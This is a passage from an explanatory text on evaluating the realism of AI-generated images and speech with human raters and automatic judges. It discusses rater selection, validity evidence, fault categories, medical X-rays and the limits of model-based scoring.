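Researchers also select raters by excluding some participants. Gray and colleagues used five catch trials, in which a chair or a lamp appeared instead of a face and participants had to refrain from answering. They excluded anyone who got fewer than three right. Geissler and colleagues gave two attention checks, then two honesty checks that asked people whether they had answered at random or looked the pictures up online. They excluded participants who failed both attention checks or both honesty checks, and dropped answers about pictures that participants had seen before.

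Careless raters push accuracy towards 50%. If attentive people are right 80% of the time and a fifth of the sample clicks at random, measured accuracy falls to 74% and the generator looks more realistic than it is. With hyperrealistic faces, careless raters make the generator look less realistic than it is. If attentive people are right only 42% of the time, the same careless fifth raises measured accuracy to nearly 44%.

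Exclusions can also make groups less comparable. In the single-face task, Gray and colleagues excluded 27 of 90 untrained super-recognizers (30%) but only seven of 83 trained ones (8%). They also excluded 13 of 74 untrained online controls (18%). If the catch trials removed careless people, the untrained super-recognizers who remained were an unusually careful group, and the benefit of training may be larger than it looks. If many of those excluded had misunderstood the instruction not to answer, removing them may have made little difference. Repeating the analysis with everyone included would be a fair check. Geissler and colleagues ran a similar check with a stricter rule, removing 40 people who had failed either honesty check, and their main results held.

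Researchers shouldn't exclude people for doing badly on the test items. If a thousand people guess on 20 portraits and a researcher drops everyone who gets fewer than 10 right, the rest will average about 57%, as if they could see a difference. A qualifying test with separate images, such as HYPE's, avoids this mistake because luck in the first test doesn't carry over to the second.

The analysts' study used no attention checks because its participants were trained professionals working under supervision. That seems sensible for a research session with 32 people, where each exclusion would noticeably shrink the sample.

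### Whose judgment does the score describe?

Gray and colleagues' untrained online participants accepted 69% of the generated faces as real, while trained super-recognizers accepted 36% of the same faces. These figures describe different groups of people, so which one to use depends on the claim, as does the choice between professional and lay raters.

The choice of raters can change how generators rank as well as what scores they get. Suppose one generator makes bland faces with perfect teeth, and another makes distinctive faces with an occasional extra tooth. Raters trained to look for rendering faults would favour the first, while raters trained with DISCERN-AI would favour the second. Untrained raters might prefer the first because its faces look familiar.

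Even an attention check narrows the population. Researchers have good reason to exclude someone who rushes through a paid study, but people who scroll past a portrait in half a second are part of the audience for fake profiles. It is better to reproduce this hurried viewing in the task, for example by showing each portrait briefly, and still require raters to pay attention.

Researchers who use skilled raters to find faults can keep a second, unselected sample to estimate how many people a picture would fool. Geissler and colleagues' control group, which took the same test without a lesson, is an example. A paper that uses selected raters should report the qualifying score, how many people failed to reach it and what training the raters received. Without these details, readers can't tell whether a generator that fooled 40% of "participants" was tested on the general public or only on the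 few who passed a difficult test.

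## When do repeatable ratings measure realism?

Suppose portraits from generator A average 4.1 for realism and portraits from generator B average 3.6. A month later, new raters give almost the same scores, and the researchers conclude that A is more realistic.

Using repeatable ratings of portraits to compare the realism of image generators requires four assumptions. The question has to get raters to judge realism rather than, say, sharpness. Raters have to use cues that bear on realism, such as an earring that merges into the hair, and ignore how attractive the person in the portrait is. The portraits in the test have to be typical of what each generator makes. And the result has to hold outside the study, for example when someone glances at a profile picture on a phone. Repeating the study with the same question, the same portraits and similar raters tests none of these assumptions, because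 the second study will have the same faults as the first.

### Four kinds of evidence

Content evidence shows that the questions cover what the score is supposed to measure. A questionnaire on the realism of full-length portraits leaves out something important if it covers skin and lighting but not hands.

Evidence is convergent when different ways of measuring realism give similar results. Vats, Pedersen and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating clinical diversity and plausibility of synthetic capsule endoscopic images*, used two ways to measure the realism of generated pictures like those from a capsule camera, which a patient swallows so that doctors can see the gut. Eight experts labelled single pictures as real or generated and were right 52.8% of the time, close to guessing. Six of them also ranked sets of two real and two generated pictures by realism. A generated picture came first in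 63.5% of the rankings, compared with the 50% expected if both kinds looked equally real. Generated pictures took both top places in 10.8%, compared with an expected 17%. One explanation is that the generated pictures varied more, so that the best looked more real than the real ones and the worst looked less real. But the experts differed a lot. One put a generated picture first in only 30% of the sets, while two did so in 81%. The two tasks therefore agree only roughly.

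Discriminant evidence shows that realism scores differ from scores for other attributes, such as quality. A blurred news photograph, for example, should score high on realism and low on quality. If the two scores always rise and fall together, raters may be judging the same thing both times.

Criterion evidence shows that the score predicts a separate outcome that matters. For cloned voices, researchers could check whether naturalness ratings predict how many people mistake each voice for the real person's on a phone call.

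In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, Kamali and colleagues define photorealism by how often people fail to tell generated pictures from photographs, because they consider answers to "Is the image photorealistic?" too subjective. This avoids having to guess what raters mean by "photorealistic", but the result depends on how suspicious people are and on which photographs are in the test. Ratings and detection rates can also give different results. Visual professionals in Velásquez-Salamanca and colleagues' study gave generated images higher realism ratings than other people did, although they were no worse at detecting them.

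### The Visual Verity questionnaire

Aziz and colleagues gathered some of this evidence for Visual Verity, their questionnaire on photorealism, image quality and how well a picture matches its caption. Each scale began with five statements, which people answered from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". For photorealism, people rated how far they agreed that the image looks like a photograph of a real scene, that they could imagine seeing it in the real world, and that its details, textures and lighting look realistic. The quality statements cover sharpness, colour, resolution, visible artifacts and overall satisfaction.

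Aziz and colleagues then used factor analysis, which finds groups of statements whose ratings rise and fall together. In a sample of 200 people, the statements formed the three intended groups. The photorealism group accounted for as much variation as 7.3 average statements, but the quality group accounted for only 1.1, barely above the usual minimum of 1 for keeping a group. They removed two statements that were related to more than one group, including "The image has no visible artifacts or distortions."

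In a second sample of 300, Cronbach's alpha was between 0.93 and 0.95 for all three scales. This statistic, which is different from Krippendorff's alpha, measures how strongly the answers within a scale correlate. Such high values mean that each scale is consistent, but they don't show that it measures realism, because five nearly identical questions about sharpness would be just as consistent.

To test whether the scales measure different things, the researchers calculated the heterotrait–monotrait ratio (HTMT):

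HTMT = r(between) / √(r(within 1) × r(within 2))

Here r(between) is the average correlation between questions from different scales, and the other two terms are the average correlations within each scale. For example, if questions correlate at 0.75 within each scale and 0.58 across scales, the ratio is 0.77. Aziz and colleagues report a ratio of 0.77 for photorealism and quality, and 0.53 for photorealism and caption match.

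They take values below 0.90 as strong evidence that the scales are distinct, but a ratio of 0.77 means that the two underlying scores still share about 59% of their variation. Some of this overlap may come from GLIDE, an older generator that did badly on everything, because one very poor generator can make any two scores rise and fall together.

The average scores are better evidence that people distinguished realism from quality. Real photographs scored about 1.3 points higher than DALL·E 3's pictures for photorealism but lower for quality, at 3.57 compared with 3.98. People who treated the two questions as the same wouldn't have ranked the photographs and DALL·E 3's pictures in opposite orders. The paper's tables of significance tests for quality and captions have evidently been swapped, because the differences in each table match the average scores for the other. This makes the tests seem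 to contradict the quality result, but when the tables are switched back, DALL·E 3's lead in quality is significant.

The questions still have problems. One quality statement describes the colours as "vibrant and lifelike", but a photograph of a street on a grey day can be lifelike without being vibrant. For the real photographs, 19% of people strongly disagreed with this statement, compared with 9% for DALL·E 3's pictures, which had more saturated colours. Removing the statement about artifacts made the scales more statistically distinct, but it also removed the only direct question about visible faults, which often reveal that a picture is generated.

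### Five kinds of fault

Even a questionnaire that separates realism from quality can combine very different faults in its realism score. Kamali and colleagues sort the faults in generated pictures of people into five categories. They looked for these faults in 218 pictures that fewer than 80% of people had recognised as generated. They also had GPT-3.5 sort 34,675 comments in which people explained why they thought a picture was generated.

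| Kind of fault | Example | Pictures with the fault | Comments mentioning it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomical implausibility | A neck that is far too long | 51.4% | 61% |
| Stylistic artifact | Waxy skin | 39.0% | 30% |
| Functional implausibility | A backpack strap that merges into a jacket | 58.7% | 21% |
| Violation of physics | Shadows that fall in different directions | 9.2% | 15% |
| Sociocultural implausibility | Soldiers in the wrong uniform | 5.5% | 4% |

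The portrait of the woman at the window has two of these faults, poreless skin and an earring that blends into her hair. If a rater gives it a 3, the number doesn't show which fault lowered the score. Two generators could both average 3.6, one because it draws bad hands and the other because it puts soldiers in the wrong uniforms. The generators would need different fixes, and people who don't know the uniforms would find the second generator's images much more convincing.

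Functional faults were the most common in the pictures, but people mentioned anatomical faults almost three times as often as functional ones. This suggests that they look at faces and hands more than at objects. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the comments also covered easier pictures, which may have had more obvious anatomical faults. People's explanations also may not match the cues they used.

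Counting faults wouldn't measure realism well. One picture had a misshapen hand, an odd table, odd wall panels and an overly soft face, yet only 38% of people recognised it as generated. In another, three students had badly drawn fingers, and 84% recognised it.

### Scene complexity and viewing time

The main part of Kamali and colleagues' experiment ran on a public website from February to June 2024. It collected 539,749 answers from 37,568 people about 149 photographs and 450 pictures from Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion. People recognised 76% of the generated pictures and 74% of the photographs, which gives a d' of about 1.35 and almost no bias towards either answer. But accuracy on individual generated pictures ranged from 32% to 99%.

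The researchers expected complex generated scenes to be easier to detect, because more people and objects give the generator more chances to make mistakes. The table shows accuracy by type of scene, from simplest to most complex.

| Scene | Generated pictures | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Portrait | 72.7% | 71.1% |
| One person, full body | 77.2% | 75.5% |
| Posed group | 76.2% | 76.7% |
| Candid group | 73.4% | 74.8% |

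Kamali and colleagues conclude that accuracy increases with scene complexity. Portraits were the hardest to judge, but generated candid groups were almost as hard. The published margins of error are well under a point for most scene types, but they seem to be calculated as if every answer were independent. When the researchers treated pictures as the sample, the margin for all generated pictures was about 1.5 points either way. It must be wider for a single scene type, so the 0.7-point gap between portraits and candid groups could easily come from the choice of pictures.

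The comparison also leaves out pictures that more than 90% of people judged correctly. If many of these were complicated scenes with obvious mistakes, the table understates how much complexity helps people. The mix of generators also differed, since three quarters of the Stable Diffusion pictures were portraits, compared with 30% of the others.

The evidence on viewing time is stronger because the website assigned viewing times at random. After a person's first five pictures, each new picture stayed visible for 1, 5, 10 or 20 seconds, or for as long as the person liked. Accuracy on both photographs and generated pictures was 72% at one second and 77% at five. It then levelled off for photographs but rose for generated pictures, to 80% at 10 seconds and 82% at 20. From 1 to 20 seconds, d' therefore rose from about 1.2 to 1.65.

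Accuracy changed much more for some pictures than it did on average. Only 27% of people recognised one picture as generated after one second, but 70% did after 20 seconds. Unlimited time raised accuracy by 18 points for pictures with functional faults, compared with 11 points for those with anatomical or stylistic ones. A generator that makes slack guitar strings could therefore score better than one that makes waxy skin in a one-second test, but worse in a longer one. Aziz and colleagues required people to spend at least two minutes on each picture, so their scores may be a poor guide to what people believe while scrolling.

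### Do the items represent the system?

Kamali and colleagues generated more than 3,000 pictures and chose 450 that didn't look artificial at first glance. To measure the effect of this choice, they took 39 of the chosen pictures, generated at least 11 new ones from each picture's prompt, and kept them all. The chosen pictures were more convincing than 84% of the 482 new ones.

Choosing the best pictures lowered people's accuracy by an average of 7.8 percentage points for Midjourney, 16.9 for Stable Diffusion and 19.0 for Firefly. For portraits, average accuracy differed by only three points across the three generators, so a researcher who picks the best of a dozen pictures from one generator and the first picture from another could easily reverse the generators' ranking.

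Researchers can use selected pictures to support claims about deliberate fakes because, as Miller and colleagues pointed out, people who post such fakes also discard the faulty ones. For claims about typical output, researchers need a random sample. In both cases, they should report how many pictures they discarded. They should take the same care with prompts, because in this experiment a prompt for a blond faculty member's portrait produced convincing pictures much more reliably than one for an astronaut's family photo with two toddlers.

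Resolution can hide faults or reveal where a picture came from. Aziz and colleagues resized every picture to 299 by 299 pixels to make the comparison fair. This prevents people from using size as a clue, but the result then applies only to small pictures, as with HYPE's 64-pixel faces.

Compression works in a similar way. If all the photographs come from social media and have the blocky marks of repeated compression, raters can learn to call clean pictures generated. They would seem good at detecting generated pictures but would only be recognising compression. Compressing all the pictures equally would remove this clue, but it could also blur the boundary between the earring and the hair.

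Cropping can remove clues that an image is generated, such as the hands, the background or the frame of a mirror with an impossible reflection. Kamali and colleagues cite research in which cropping, resizing and compression together lowered detection software's accuracy from 90% to 85%. People may react differently, since a tight crop on a face could also make them look more closely at the skin. For speech, Cooper and colleagues warn that volume affects ratings of naturalness, so researchers should make all recordings equally loud.

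The choice of real items matters just as much. In Kamali and colleagues' experiment, people recognised individual photographs as real between 28% and 92% of the time. If another researcher compared the same generated pictures with heavily retouched studio portraits, people might mistake 45% of the real items for generated ones instead of 26%. Even if they still detected 76% of the generated pictures, d' would fall from 1.35 to 0.83, and the generator would seem more realistic although its pictures hadn't changed. The real items should therefore be the kind of photographs that the generated ones are supposed to pass for.

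### A convincing X-ray with the wrong disease

Medical images show why realism and usefulness need separate tests. In *Evaluating diagnostic content of AI-generated chest radiography*, Myong, Yoon and colleagues (2023) used a GAN to turn normal chest X-rays into images meant to show an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs or a lung mass. Five radiologists from three hospitals judged whether each of 103 X-rays was real or generated, without knowing that 55 were generated.

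The radiologists were right 66.2% of the time. The paper gives two figures for the share of generated X-rays they detected, 53.5% and 57.8%, but only the second agrees with the individual results. Myong and colleagues say this isn't significantly better than guessing and conclude that the X-rays looked realistic to experts. However, the radiologists recognised about 76% of the real X-rays. Their d' was therefore about 0.9, so they could often tell the difference, although they leaned towards answering "real".

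In a second task, the radiologists had to choose the right finding for 103 real and 103 generated X-rays. For the generated ones, the right answer was the finding that the GAN was supposed to produce in the image.

| Finding | Correct on real X-rays | Correct on generated X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 48.3% | 83.5% |
| Fluid around the lungs | 61.3% | 80.8% |
| Lung mass | 38.5% | 25.3% |
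| No findings | 88.7% | 81.9% |
| All | 58.6% | 73.7% |

Overall, the generated X-rays appear to contain more diagnostic information than the real ones, but this depends on the disease. Myong and colleagues think that the GAN exaggerates large features such as an enlarged heart. This makes diagnosis easier, but a student who learned from such X-rays might miss a milder case in a real patient. Some of the radiologists' answers on real X-rays may also have been wrongly counted as errors, because software had assigned many of the labels in the public collections.

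For lung masses, 25.3% is about what random guessing among the four answers would score, so the GAN may often have failed to draw a recognisable mass. However, the drop from 38.5% just missed statistical significance, and low resolution probably made masses hard to see in both kinds of X-ray. The images were 256 pixels square, while radiologists normally work with images at least 2,048 pixels square, which have at least 64 times as many pixels.

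Every radiologist might take a generated X-ray for a genuine one even though the mass it was supposed to show is missing. Their judgment of its realism would be correct, because it does look like a genuine X-ray. The result would show that the GAN had learned the general appearance of chest X-rays but not how to show a mass.

A sequence of images can also be wrong even if each image looks real. Vats and colleagues therefore asked six experts separately whether sequences of generated images, from healthy to severely diseased, could occur in a patient. The average answer was 3.68 out of 5, between "neutral" and "likely".

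Researchers can test directly whether generated images are useful. When Myong and colleagues added generated X-rays to the training data for diagnostic software, the best model's accuracy on a separate collection of real X-rays rose from 78.7% to 83.9%. This is good evidence that the generated X-rays helped train the software, but the test didn't measure whether they would fool a radiologist.

### Natural sentences in an unnatural conversation

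Listening tests for speech usually use isolated sentences. If a shop assistant asks "You ordered the red one, didn't you?", a speaker who replies "I ordered the green one" should stress "green". A voice that stressed "ordered" would seem not to have understood the question, but the same recording might get a 5 in a listening test that played the reply alone.

*Beyond Naturalness* (Bamgbose, Shah and colleagues, 2026) divides naturalness into ten dimensions, including pronunciation, word stress, intonation, speaking rate and emotional tone. Several of these depend on what has just been said. A cheerful "Of course!" is a natural answer to a request for a window seat but not to a request to cancel a dead relative's ticket. Bamgbose and colleagues acknowledge that many of their test sentences are short, averaging seven or eight words, and have no preceding conversation.

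A conversation also requires abilities that ratings of single sentences can't measure. The system has to start speaking at the right moment, stop when someone interrupts, and still sound like the same person after twenty turns. A voice that says "um" and pauses as if to think might get lower ratings in an isolated sentence but sound more human in a conversation.

Researchers could check whether isolated ratings predict naturalness in dialogue by playing the same recordings alone to one group of listeners and as replies in a conversation to another. If the two groups rank the systems differently, the isolated ratings are a poor guide to dialogue. Testing timing and interruptions would still require people to talk to the system.

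### Ratings as the standard for automatic judges

Researchers usually test an automatic judge of realism by correlating its scores with people's ratings. Even a perfect judge won't reach a correlation of 1 if the ratings contain random error. In classical test theory, a rating X is the sum of a true score T and a random error E that is unrelated to it. Reliability is the share of the variance in X that comes from T, so the correlation between the true score and the ratings is:

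r(T, X) = √(V(T) / V(X)) = √reliability

If ratings have a reliability of 0.64, even a perfect predictor of the true score will correlate with them at no more than 0.80, apart from chance variation in the sample. An automatic judge that correlates with the ratings at 0.72 has an estimated correlation with the true score of 0.72/0.80 = 0.90.

The "true score" is the average that the ratings would approach if researchers could repeat them endlessly, so it includes any bias that raters share. Suppose 40% of the variance in realism ratings comes from realism, 24% from a shared preference for sharp pictures and 36% from random error, and that sharpness is unrelated to realism. The reliability is 0.64 (0.40 + 0.24), because the shared preference counts as part of the true score. The table compares three automatic judges.

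| What the automatic judge measures | Correlation with these ratings | Correlation if random error disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Realism and sharpness, weighted as raters weight them | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Realism only | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Sharpness only | 0.49 | 0.61 |

When raters share a preference for something other than realism, a researcher who chooses the judge that correlates best with their ratings may reject one that measures realism perfectly. Hiring more raters doesn't help, because averaging more ratings reduces random error but leaves the shared preference.

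Real raters can share a bias too. In Vats and colleagues' study, two experts from the same hospital agreed closely about which pictures were real, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.83 on the pictures that all the experts saw. But their accuracy was only about 57% and 55%. They agreed too closely for both to have been guessing at random, so they must have relied on similar cues that had little to do with where the pictures came from. For all eight experts, alpha was only 0.17.

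An automatic judge's ratings can also correlate with people's even when the two give weight to different things. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson asked more than 40 AI researchers to compare pairs of pictures on overall quality and six specific attributes. GPT-4o's overall ratings correlated with theirs at 0.46 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's at 0.41. Claude's overall ratings depended strongly on whether the pictures contained the requested objects, which mattered much less to the researchers. If a generator improved only at including the right objects, Claude's score for it could rise without people liking its pictures more.

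People's ratings of different attributes were also more closely related to one another than the models' ratings were. The researchers see this as a weakness of the models, but people's ratings could instead reflect a halo effect, in which someone who likes a picture rates everything about it highly. In that case, the models may have been better than people at judging each attribute separately.

Newer models are much better judges, but they judge some aspects of an image better than others. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on questions about generated and real images. Gemini 3 Pro scored about eight points higher overall than the best of five human experts. It ranked first for authenticity, which includes telling real images from generated ones, but only 17th for quality. GPT-5.2 correctly labelled only 63.6% of images as real or generated, yet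 it answered more than 80% of the questions correctly for most of the more specific kinds of authenticity problem. An automatic judge that agrees with people about one aspect of an image may therefore be a poor choice for another.

Judges may also tend to see what a picture was supposed to show. When the picture didn't match its prompt, the models' accuracy was about 10 points lower, although they never saw the prompt. In 89% of their errors on these pictures, they gave the answer that would have been right if the generator had followed the prompt. If a hand has six fingers, for example, a model may answer "five" because hands usually have five. The 89% overstates this tendency, because many of the questions had only two possible answers, so the only wrong answer was the intended one. But if the tendency is real, such judges will overlook the kind of fault that makes a generated picture unrealistic.

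Programs that predict mean opinion scores (MOS) for speech have similar gaps. Bamgbose and colleagues deliberately added errors to synthetic speech, such as "seeb" for "seed", and had three linguists check the results. None of the four predictors they tested reliably detected mispronounced words or stress on the wrong syllable. UTMOSv2's scores had a correlation of 0.00 with correct pronunciation and 0.39 with a suitable speaking rate. A developer who used it to choose between two voices could end up with the one that mispronounces more words. Cooper and colleagues add that such predictors can fail on speech unlike their training data, for instance in another language. They also want papers to call the results "predicted MOS", because no listener gave those scores.

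Researchers can test whether agreement comes from realism or a shared bias by changing one feature and keeping the rest the same. For example, they could slightly blur a random half of the real photographs and a random half of the generated portraits, then collect new ratings and automatic scores. If raters and the automatic judge both favor sharp generated portraits over blurred photographs, their agreement comes from a shared preference for sharpness.
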